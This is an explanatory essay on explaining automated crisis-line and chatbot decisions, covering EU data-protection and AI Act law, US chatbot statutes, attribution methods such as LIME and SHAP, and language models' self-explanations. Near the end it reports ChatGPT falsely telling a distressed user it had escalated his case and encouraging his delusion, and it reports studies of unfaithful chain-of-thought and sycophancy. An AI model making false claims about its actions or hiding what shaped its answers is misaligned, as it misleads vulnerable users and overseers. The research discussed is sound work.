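The Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. An organisation is not excused from this duty because its system is complicated.

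The words "actually applied" make this a right to an explanation rather than a justification. The Court also held that if the real assessment differed from the one CK had seen, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one.

The Court suggested that it might be acceptable to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Ruth's helpline could tell her that she would have stayed ninth without the words about not feeling safe. That would be a short, clear explanation, provided somebody has tested whether it is true.

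The list of other people's scores raises the same difficulty as explaining Ruth's place to the man she overtook. Under the ruling, an organisation that thinks an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The man would probably never read Ruth's message, but a regulator could read it on his behalf. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

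### When a crisis decision is fully automated

The GDPR's right to an explanation is easiest to invoke when no human has taken part in the decision. In Trusted Contact, a reviewer reads the conversation before OpenAI alerts anyone, so Article 22 probably does not cover the alert. However, human involvement does not always take a decision outside Article 22. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with someone. If reviewers approved nearly every flag after a glance, a user could argue that the classifier had in effect made the decision. But SCHUFA involved a score passed to another company, and it is unclear how far the reasoning extends to reviewers who work for the company that runs the classifier.

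A queue that software reorders by itself fits Article 22 better, because an extra hour's wait could matter a great deal to someone in danger. The safety router is also automatic, but a reply from a different model is unlikely to count as a significant effect.

Crisis services face a further restriction because a message about suicidal thoughts reveals the writer's health. Article 22 bars fully automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest recognised in law. Ruth's helpline would need to meet one of those conditions before its software moved anybody.

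People whose cases fall outside Article 22 keep the ordinary right to see their personal data. In CK's case the Court treated the credit profile as data she could obtain under that right. A flagged user could presumably ask for a stored risk score too, though they could not tell from the number alone how the system arrived at it.

### Emergency calls under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions in which a human takes part. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".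 If those elements include the standard the organisation applied, the explanation will contain part of a justification.

The Article 86 right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, as Górski points out for credit scoring. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect beyond the GDPR. That seems less true of emergency services, where a dispatcher usually makes the final decision, so the GDPR right may not apply.

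Point 5(d) of Annex III lists systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or set priorities for dispatching them. It also covers systems that triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), open for comment until July 2026, classify a program as high-risk if it listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, or if it picks out urgent calls waiting in a queue. A human still decides in both cases, but the Commission considers that human involvement does not change what a system is for. A program that only transcribes a panicked caller's words and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not evaluate the call.

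Another of the draft's examples, a chatbot that assesses how urgent people's messages to emergency mental health services are, is close to Ruth's case. It would be high-risk even if it makes no diagnosis. It is less certain whether a charity's helpline counts as such a service. The Commission looks to EU telecoms law for the meaning of "emergency call". That definition includes text messages, but it concerns contact with an answering point run by a public authority or by a private organisation that the state recognises.

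A general chatbot's crisis flag most likely falls outside point 5(d). Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, and someone confiding in ChatGPT is not contacting an emergency answering point. Trusted Contact alerts a friend, who then decides whether to call for help. The draft also covers systems that detect emergencies without a call, but only if their specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency services. A flag built to dispatch an ambulance automatically could therefore fall within point 5(d).

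An Austrian government consumer manual from the Sozialministerium (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Article 86 right, which was correct when it was written. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with the Article 26 duty to notify people, to 2 December 2027. It did not change the start date of Article 86, so the right formally exists already, but there is probably no high-risk system to use it against until the classification rules apply. A court could read the provisions differently.

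A system already on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public dispatch centre that installs a system in early 2027 might therefore owe callers no Article 86 explanation until 2030, and a private helpline might never owe one if its system's design never changes significantly.

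The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI was not postponed, and the law firm Reed Smith lists it among the rules that apply from 2 August 2026. The duty entitles a distressed user to be told that they are talking to an AI system, but not that the system has flagged them.

### California and New York

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs. That seems broad enough to include general chatbots such as ChatGPT. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, which makes it easier to argue that general chatbots are excluded.

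Both laws require operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must include referring them to a crisis service. In the study by Rein and colleagues, one model returned blank replies. These would be hard to reconcile with either law if the user had said they were suicidal and no referral appeared elsewhere on the screen.

Neither law requires the operator to say which words prompted a referral or how certain the system was. California requires operators to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These measures help the public judge a service as a whole. Both laws entitle an individual to see the referral during the conversation, but not to be told the reasons for it.

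The California and New York laws also differ in what a user can do when an operator breaks the rules. In California, a person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, enforcement is up to the state's attorney general.

### A month to answer

An organisation normally has one month to answer a request under the GDPR, or up to three if the request is complex. OpenAI aims to finish its review of a possible Trusted Contact alert in under an hour, and Ruth's place in the queue matters for minutes. Even a prompt legal answer therefore arrives long after the decision has taken effect. If the answer is disputed, the process can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not given CK enough information or a sufficient reason for withholding it. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later,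 and the case then went back to Vienna.

A late explanation can still help to correct a record. According to the Court of Justice, people need to be able to see what an organisation holds about them to exercise other rights, including the rights to correct or erase data, object to its use, go to court and claim compensation. Suppose one of ChatGPT's safety summaries wrongly records that a user talked about hurting herself, when she was describing a novel. Under the GDPR, she could ask to see the summary and have it corrected before it influenced another conversation. But OpenAI keeps these summaries only for a limited time, so hers might be gone before OpenAI had to respond.

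She could also complain to a data protection regulator, which can demand information the company would not give her. If the error had led to an alert that damaged her relationship with her sister, she would need to show that the misreading caused the harm before she could get compensation, and the explanation might help her do that.

Even the present time limits and rights could change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process, after disagreement over its content delayed a vote planned for late June.

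### Whether explanations do what the law wants from reasons

Some legal scholars doubt that giving such explanations to the people affected is worthwhile. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) begin *The Case Against Explainability* by identifying four purposes of the legal duty to give reasons: to make decisions better and fairer, to help people contest them, to show respect for the human agency of both sides, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

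Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that much of the value of giving reasons comes from its effect on the person who has to give them. A judge who knows that she must write a public judgment thinks more slowly and carefully, and may reach a different decision as a result. A classifier is under no such pressure, and its explanation has no human judgement behind it for the user to recognise. They also doubt that a classifier's explanation is what lawyers normally mean by the term, which makes it less useful for contesting a decision.

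The remaining function of an explanation is to support authority by making decisions easier to accept. Machine explanations may do this very well even when they are unreliable. Language models are increasingly able to produce persuasive text, so Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear that companies or the systems themselves could manipulate people. They conclude that a right to explanation may sometimes do more harm than good.

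The best reply is that reasons can help a person contest a decision even if giving them did not improve it. In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that people cannot make full use of their right to contest an automated decision unless they first understand what led to it. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, likewise argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Pressure to take care also remains, because people choose the classifier and set its threshold. A helpline manager who may have to defend a threshold of 80 to a regulator has a reason to choose it carefully.

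CK's case also supports part of the criticism. The agency's explanation apparently did not match what its system had done, and a less persistent customer might have accepted it. But the mismatch was discovered because she could compare the explanation with the refusal and a court was willing to examine both. The reply to the criticism therefore holds only where someone with the power to check the explanation does so.

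The criticism is strongest during a crisis. A caller in ninth place has no time to contest the order of the queue, so telling her why she is ninth may do little more than persuade her to accept her place. A month later, the same explanation could give her grounds for a complaint.

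## After-the-fact explanations of risk classifiers

A modern text classifier produces a score through millions of small calculations, none of which includes a reason. To tell a caller which of her words affected her place in the queue, a helpline therefore has to run a separate method on the classifier after the decision.

Researchers judge an after-the-fact explanation by its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful.

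### LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation

LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods. They give each part of an input, such as a word in a message, a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated classifier with a much simpler model that only has to be accurate for inputs similar to the one in question. For a text message, it works like this:

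1. Make many copies of the message and delete a random selection of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores. A linear model gives each word a fixed number of points and adds up the points for the words that are present.
5. Report the few words with the most points.

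LIME selects the simple model *g* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where L measures how badly *g* matches the classifier *f*, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME doesn't use the classifier's internal workings, so it can be applied to any kind of classifier.

SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features of an input as the players and the score as the winnings. Imagine adding the features one at a time and noting how much the score changes when a particular feature arrives. The change may depend on which features are already there, so the Shapley value is the average over every possible order of arrival:

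$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley values have three attractive properties. They add up to the difference between the input's score and a baseline score, a feature that is missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when the classifier changes in a way that makes the feature contribute more. Lundberg and Lee argued that no other way of dividing up the score has all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) later proved a version of this result with an extra symmetry condition, which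 Lundberg and Lee had considered redundant.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Several counterfactual explanations can be true of the same decision, and Wachter and colleagues think giving people more than one may often help.

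### One message, several correct answers

Suppose a helpline uses a classifier that checks each message for a phrase expressing hopelessness and a reference to time. The helpline flags messages that score above 0.5.

| Features in the message | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.85 |

A caller's message contains both features, so it scores 0.85 and the helpline flags it.

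A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score across the possible orders of adding the features. If A is added first, it raises the score by 0.20, and B then adds 0.60. If B is added first, the score doesn't change, and A then adds 0.80. The averages are 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B. They sum to 0.80, the difference in score between this message and one with neither feature.

Deleting A from the complete message lowers the score by 0.80, to 0.05. Deleting B instead lowers it by 0.60, to 0.25. The two drops add up to 1.40, more than the whole rise of 0.80, because 0.60 of that rise occurs only when A and B are both present, so deleting either one removes it. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that, in general, the effects of deleting single features need not add up to the total.

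Either deletion takes the score below 0.5, so there are two true counterfactual explanations. The helpline would not have flagged the message if either the phrase of hopelessness or the reference to time had been missing.

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the feature add by itself? | 0.20 | 0 |
| What is its Shapley share of the 0.80 rise? | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| How far would the score fall without it? | 0.80 | 0.60 |
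| Would the flag disappear without it? | Yes | Yes |

Every entry in this table is correct. A reviewer who suspects that the classifier misread the reference to time needs the last row. A developer who wants to know whether references to time are a warning sign by themselves needs the top row, and the Shapley value of 0.30 could easily mislead them.

The Shapley value splits the joint effect of 0.60 equally, giving 0.30 to each feature. This convention is reasonable, but nothing in the classifier requires it. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proposes dividing joint effects according to how the score changes as the input moves from the baseline to its final values, and treats the equal split as a special case.

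LIME's results depend on how much weight it gives to the altered copies. If all four versions of the message count equally, the best linear model gives A 0.50 and B 0.30, the same as the Shapley values. If the versions missing one feature instead count half as much as the original, and the version missing both counts a tenth as much, LIME gives A 0.68 and B 0.48. The results get closer to the deletion effects of 0.80 and 0.60 as the version missing both features counts less.

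### A German text line for young people

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) used SHAP on a classifier for krisenchat, a German crisis text line for people up to age 25. Trained raters sorted 1,348 chat sessions into those with no sign of suicidality, those with suicidal thoughts, and those with more advanced signs, such as an intention to act. The researchers trained the classifier, which is based on a language model, on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337.

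The classifier was 79% accurate. It correctly classified nearly all the non-suicidal sessions, but only 65% of those with suicidal thoughts and 72% of those with more advanced signs. Most of its mistakes were between the two suicidal groups, and it classified only about 1% of suicidal sessions as non-suicidal.

The classifier's accuracy in everyday use at krisenchat would differ from 79%, because the researchers copied sessions from the rarer groups until all three groups in the test set were the same size. The 79% is therefore the average of the three recognition rates. The researchers also found that the classifier's stated probabilities were not reliable enough, and they would want to recalibrate it before clinical use.

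SHAP linked suicidal thoughts to self-reference, negation, low self-esteem, isolation and an emphasis on problems. Sessions with more advanced signs had similar features, along with absolutist language (words like "always" and "never") and more explicit references to harm. Thomas and colleagues note that this fits earlier research on how suicidal people write, which they take as validating their results. The match makes the list plausible, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a list can match what psychologists expect and still misdescribe the classifier.

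An attribution can be hard to interpret. For privacy reasons, Thomas and colleagues illustrated their explanations with an invented chat in which the writer misspells the German for "broke up". SHAP gave the misspelled phrase little importance. In their results, they take this as a sign that the classifier copes well with typing errors, but in their limitations they write that the invented chat shows it does not fully capture misspelled language. The second reading seems more likely, since a break-up is probably relevant to how someone in crisis is feeling. The attribution alone cannot show which reading is right, because a word gets a low score both when the classifier recognizes it but gives it little weight and when the classifier fails to recognize it.

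### Mistaking a prediction for a cause

In *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) wanted to know what counsellors should say. They used chats from 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, with 6,903 people who had filled in a questionnaire about risk factors such as hopelessness before and after talking to a counsellor. They trained a classifier to predict from the conversation whether a person's answers would improve, and the best version was right 68% of the time.

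The researchers then used LIME and the classifier's internal weights to find the counsellor messages that had most influenced its predictions. They looked only at chats where the classifier was confident and correct. Two psychologists from the helpline labelled the messages. In chats that the classifier correctly expected to go well, the influential messages often offered praise, encouragement or concrete suggestions. In chats that it correctly expected not to go well, they often showed the counsellor ending the chat early, apologising for a delay or pasting in a prepared reply.

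The findings so far are about what helped a classifier make predictions. The paper's abstract goes further, reporting that prepared replies, and ending a chat early because the person was in an unsafe situation, "had negative effects on help seekers".

The study cannot show that ending a chat early causes a poor result. If someone is in an unsafe situation, the counsellor may end the chat to direct them to emergency services, and the same danger may be why their answers did not improve. The classifier can use the early ending to predict a poor result even if ending the chat was the right decision and did no harm.

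Salmi and colleagues recognise the problem in their limitations section, noting that an influential message may be a result of something else in the conversation. Their example is a counsellor who thanks someone for a compliment. The classifier treats the thanks as a good sign, but the person was presumably already grateful, and thanking people more often would not help them.

The study is still a good source of ideas. Its findings on encouragement and practical help agree with earlier research on helplines, and a helpline could test them by training some randomly chosen counsellors to encourage people more. An attribution can't replace that test. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactual explanations with the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the person is trustworthy.

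### Approximation, baselines and disagreement

The two-feature example was small enough to calculate exactly. A message of 30 words has more than a billion possible combinations of present and missing words, so SHAP software has to estimate the Shapley values from a sample. It also needs a rule for what the classifier would have done without a given word. Lundberg and Lee describe a common shortcut that treats features as independent, but words in a sentence depend on each other. Deleting words at random also produces text that nobody would write, and the classifier may behave oddly on it.

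LIME's linear model also cannot represent features that work in combination. In the example, the equally weighted linear model predicts 0.70 for the caller's message, which the classifier scored at 0.85. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user. A helpline could follow this advice by withholding any explanation that fits badly.

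The choice of baseline can matter even more. The Shapley values of 0.50 and 0.30 come from comparing the caller's message with one that contains neither feature. But messages without hopelessness may be unusual on a crisis line. If the baseline message already contains the phrase of hopelessness, that phrase gets a value of 0 and the reference to time gets the entire rise of 0.60. If the baseline already contains the reference to time instead, the phrase of hopelessness gets 0.80 and the reference to time gets 0.

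Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that all of them depend on assumptions of this kind. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions, so that readers can at least see the baseline and the other choices behind the numbers. The checklist does not identify the right baseline, since that depends on what someone wants to know. A helpline could state the comparison in its explanation, for example, by telling a caller which words set her message apart from others that express hopelessness.

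After-the-fact explanation methods often give different explanations of the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists who use these methods, and 84% said they came across such disagreements in their daily work.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because they measure different things, as in the two-feature example. Disagreement becomes a problem when an operator does not know which quantity it needs and picks whichever explanation looks best. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training classifiers so that explanation methods agree about them. The operator would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, though the methods could still all be wrong.

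### The impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common uses of attributions can be no better than guessing. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average baseline score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if considered alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

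Suppose a classifier uses only the length of a message. A 120-word message scores 0.7, and the average score is 0.4. Any complete method has to give length an attribution of +0.3. That attribution would be the same whether a 130-word message scored 0.8 or 0.5, so a reader can't conclude from it that a slightly longer message would score higher.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with many features. For any attribution and any behavior of the score near the input, there is a model that has both. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether raising the feature would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The theorem assumes a fairly flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, and a baseline that covers values some distance from the input.

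Flexible models could in theory behave this badly but rarely do so in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and other methods that focus on the area around the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

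The theorem requires features that can take many values, so it does not directly cover words that are either present or absent. A milder version of the problem still occurs with such words. The two classifiers below have the same Shapley values for a message with both features, 0.50 for feature A and 0.30 for feature B.

| Features in the message | Original classifier | Another classifier |
|---|---|---|
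| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Without the reference to time, the original classifier would not have flagged the caller, but the other classifier still would have. Nobody could discover this from the Shapley values.

They could discover it by deleting the reference to time and running the classifier again, which is essentially what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Under their results, attributions still work well for linear models, and the gradient (the slope of the score at the input) is reliable for very small changes. For other questions, an operator can decide exactly what it wants to know and test the model directly, although this can take a lot of computing. In one of their examples, testing with good reliability whether a model is sensitive to ten features takes about 20,000 runs.

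A helpline can often run the direct test easily. It takes one extra run of the classifier to be able to tell a caller that her message would have scored 0.25 without the reference to time, and anyone with access to the classifier can check that score.

The theorem is about what people can't infer from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Later papers do not always report this correctly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), for example, says the theorem shows that the two properties cannot coexist.

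Suppose two features nearly always occur together, such as phrases about being alone and phrases about being a burden. One training run may produce a classifier that relies mostly on the first, and another run on the same data may produce an equally good classifier that relies mostly on the second. No single ranking of the two features can be faithful to both classifiers. Caraker and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that a ranking method cannot at once be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and able to rank every pair of features. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

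Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models and reporting a tie where the models disagree. That would be a sensible precaution for a study like the one on krisenchat, whose researchers found that training was sensitive to the classifier's random starting point. But it doesn't help much with an individual decision. Only one classifier scored the caller's message, and she would learn little about why it flagged her from an average over 24 others. Caraker and colleagues do not dispute that SHAP can correctly describe a single model.

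Another possible repair is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual requirements are too restrictive. They keep linearity and start with models so simple that the right attribution seems obvious. These models output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it. They then build attributions for complicated models by adding these pieces together. Since their approach does not require completeness, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem need not apply to it. But avoiding the theorem does not provide a guarantee, and the resulting attribution method still depends on the choices someone makes for the simplest models.

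### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision could seriously harm someone, developers should build a model that people can understand directly instead of trying to explain an opaque one afterwards. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether such decisions ever require opaque models, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an understandable one.

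The two-feature classifier shows the appeal of a model that can be read directly. Its whole behaviour fits in a table with four rows, so the helpline needs no approximation or baseline to explain it. Before anyone called, a counsellor could see from the table that a phrase of hopelessness alone never triggers a flag. If that seemed wrong, the developers could change a number in the model. An explanation taken from the model itself is also faithful by construction.

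One objection to a list of words and points is that people express danger in countless ways, and such a list cannot easily tell a sincere statement from a quotation or a joke. A longer list might do better, but as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, nobody can take in a linear model with thousands of relevant words. If a readable classifier missed more people in danger, its readability would not justify using it.

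It is less clear how much accuracy a helpline would lose by using a readable model. In the German study, the classifier based on a language model was 79% accurate and an older type of neural network was 61% accurate. The older network was not readable either, and Thomas and colleagues admit that they put less work into it, so the gap may be exaggerated. In the Dutch study, a much simpler method based on word frequencies was 64% accurate, compared with 68% for the best model. The best model was one of the simpler designs, chosen partly because it was easier to interpret, and it beat a more elaborate one. But it still used a language model to process each message, so people could see which messages affected its prediction but not why.

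Neither study tested a carefully built readable model, so neither refutes Rudin. Rudin's argument sensibly puts the burden of proof on a helpline that wants to use an opaque classifier. The helpline should first build the best readable classifier it can and compare the two on the same messages. It might not need to interpret free text at all if it can ask people in the queue two or three direct questions and apply a simple rule to their answers.

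### Testing and track record

Other critics of after-the-fact explanation are willing to keep the opaque model. The philosopher Alex John London makes much the same point about medicine in general as Babic and colleagues make about paracetamol. The medical AI researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and that thorough testing is a more direct way to ensure a system is safe.

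The argument is strong when applied to a crisis line. It matters most to callers that the people in greatest danger get help soonest, and the helpline can measure this. Explanations may distract from this outcome, because a list of plausible words can make a bad classifier look trustworthy. If the methods that produce the list are sometimes no better than guessing, a worried supervisor would do better to look at the results for several thousand past callers.

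A common argument for after-the-fact explanations is that they can reveal problems that tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on messages it had not seen before. LIME, an explanation method, then showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing "Posting" were in the atheism group. The test did not reveal this problem because the test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern.

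Supporters of testing can rightly answer that this was a poor test, and that messages from another source would have exposed the problem. But the developers would first have needed a reason to look, just as Ruth's helpline would have needed a reason to compare callers by dialect. Attributions are probably most useful here, because they can give developers a suspicion to check by deleting "Posting" and seeing whether the predictions change. Developers can rule out a wrong attribution in a few minutes, but a caller who gets the same attribution from a helpline has no way to check it.

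Testing also has to include the people who use the system. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a classifier in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without giving a reason. On recorded calls, it recognised more cases than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not.

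Hildt suggests that dispatchers may have ignored the alerts partly because they could not tell whether an alert was right. But the classifier also raised a fairly large number of false alarms, the dispatchers may not have had enough training with it, and no study has examined their reasons. Supporters of explanation can argue that a good track record was not enough to get dispatchers to act on an alert, while supporters of testing can reply that it took a trial to find this out and would take another to show whether explanations would have made any difference.

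## Explanations a language model gives of itself

People can ask a chatbot why it did something, whereas a dispatcher can't ask a risk classifier about an alert. The chatbot's reply is a self-explanation, a language model's own statement of why it gave an output. Suppose a student named Leila types "i can't do this any more" to a chatbot, and it responds with kind words and a helpline number. When she asks why it gave her the number, it says her message sounded as if she might be thinking about suicide.

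### Where the answer comes from

The model produces that answer as it does all its other text, by processing the conversation so far, including its own earlier reply, and generating words that fit. The conversation contains no record of what led to the helpline number, so the model can't look up the reason. The answer may still be correct, because Leila's message is still there, and the parts of the model that responded to it the first time may respond again and shape the explanation. But a stranger reading the conversation could have given the same answer by guessing why anyone would offer a helpline after such a message, and the model may be doing something similar.

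Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, unlike an explanation that Leila asks for afterwards. But some of the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues on models that settled on an answer early and then went on generating reasoning.

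Users often cannot read a model's reasoning. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, had to leave closed models out of their experiments because the public has no access to those models' reasoning. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, doubt that showing reasoning to people in distress would help. For instance, a user who read a line about persuading them to change their beliefs could feel manipulated.

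A separate filter might also have added the number, or the operator's hidden instructions might require it after certain phrases. The model can report facts about the product, such as which filter acted or which model the safety router chose, only if its training or input contains them. When a filter blanks a reply, as apparently happened in the study by Rein and colleagues, a user who asks why may be asking a model that has no record of the filter.

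### The report that nobody filed

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent about three weeks convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. ChatGPT encouraged him through more than 300 hours of conversation. When he realised what had happened, he tried to report it. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" for OpenAI to review. Brooks asked for proof, and Futurism reports that the chatbot then described an automatic internal alert.

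None of this was true. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the whole conversation and did not think ChatGPT could file such a report. But he found its replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the ability, and the company confirmed that it had not. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

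ChatGPT had given Brooks a false notice. A person in danger who believes human reviewers have their case may wait for them and stop looking for help. Trusted Contact could make such a false claim easier to believe, because ChatGPT's monitoring can now lead to an alert. Operators could reduce the risk by having ordinary software display a confirmation of each report or alert in a part of the screen the model cannot write to.

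Users can report a conversation to OpenAI from the message itself or through a web form, but Brooks had asked the chatbot. He also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who sent standard replies about personalisation settings and models' tendency to make things up. Pendse and colleagues treat the case as a failure of recourse. They want companies to set up a place for such reports, with staff who investigate and tell the person what went wrong.

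### Faithful, plausible, both or neither

The company can easily expose a false statement about a report by checking whether the report exists, but a false explanation of why a model gave a helpline number is much harder to catch, especially if it is plausible.

Whether an explanation is faithful to the model's process is independent of whether the reader finds it plausible, as Leila's case can show. She wrote her message entirely in lower case. Suppose the number appeared because of either her phrase or the missing capital letters, which were common in the crisis messages the model learned from. When she asks why it appeared, the chatbot might name either cause, whichever one was responsible.

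| What really led to the number | The chatbot answers: "You said you can't do this any more." | The chatbot answers: "You wrote without capital letters." |
|---|---|---|
| Her phrase | Faithful and plausible | Neither faithful nor plausible |
| The missing capitals | Plausible but unfaithful | Faithful but implausible |

Leila sees only the answer. If it mentions her phrase, she will probably believe it, whatever the actual cause was. The faithful answer about capital letters would seem absurd to her, but a developer would most want to hear it because it reveals a fault.

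How plausible an explanation seems also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that technical language in a medical explanation may impress a patient while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation sounds right therefore measures something about them and does not measure the explanation's faithfulness.

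### Planting a cause

Researchers usually cannot observe the true cause of a language model's answer, so they often plant one. A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning or explanation mentions the hint.

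Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, they arranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked that letter when it was wrong, and that accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and included detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

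In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger test with six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so looking thorough is not evidence that an account is faithful.

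In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. The average was 53.9% when the hint appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user. That tendency could matter in a crisis chat, where someone may be hoping to hear that they don't need help.

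A simple keyword search in Young's study found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young suggests the models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the answer to a multiple-choice question would not normally explain how the model reached it. The gap still matters to someone like Leila, who sees only the answer.

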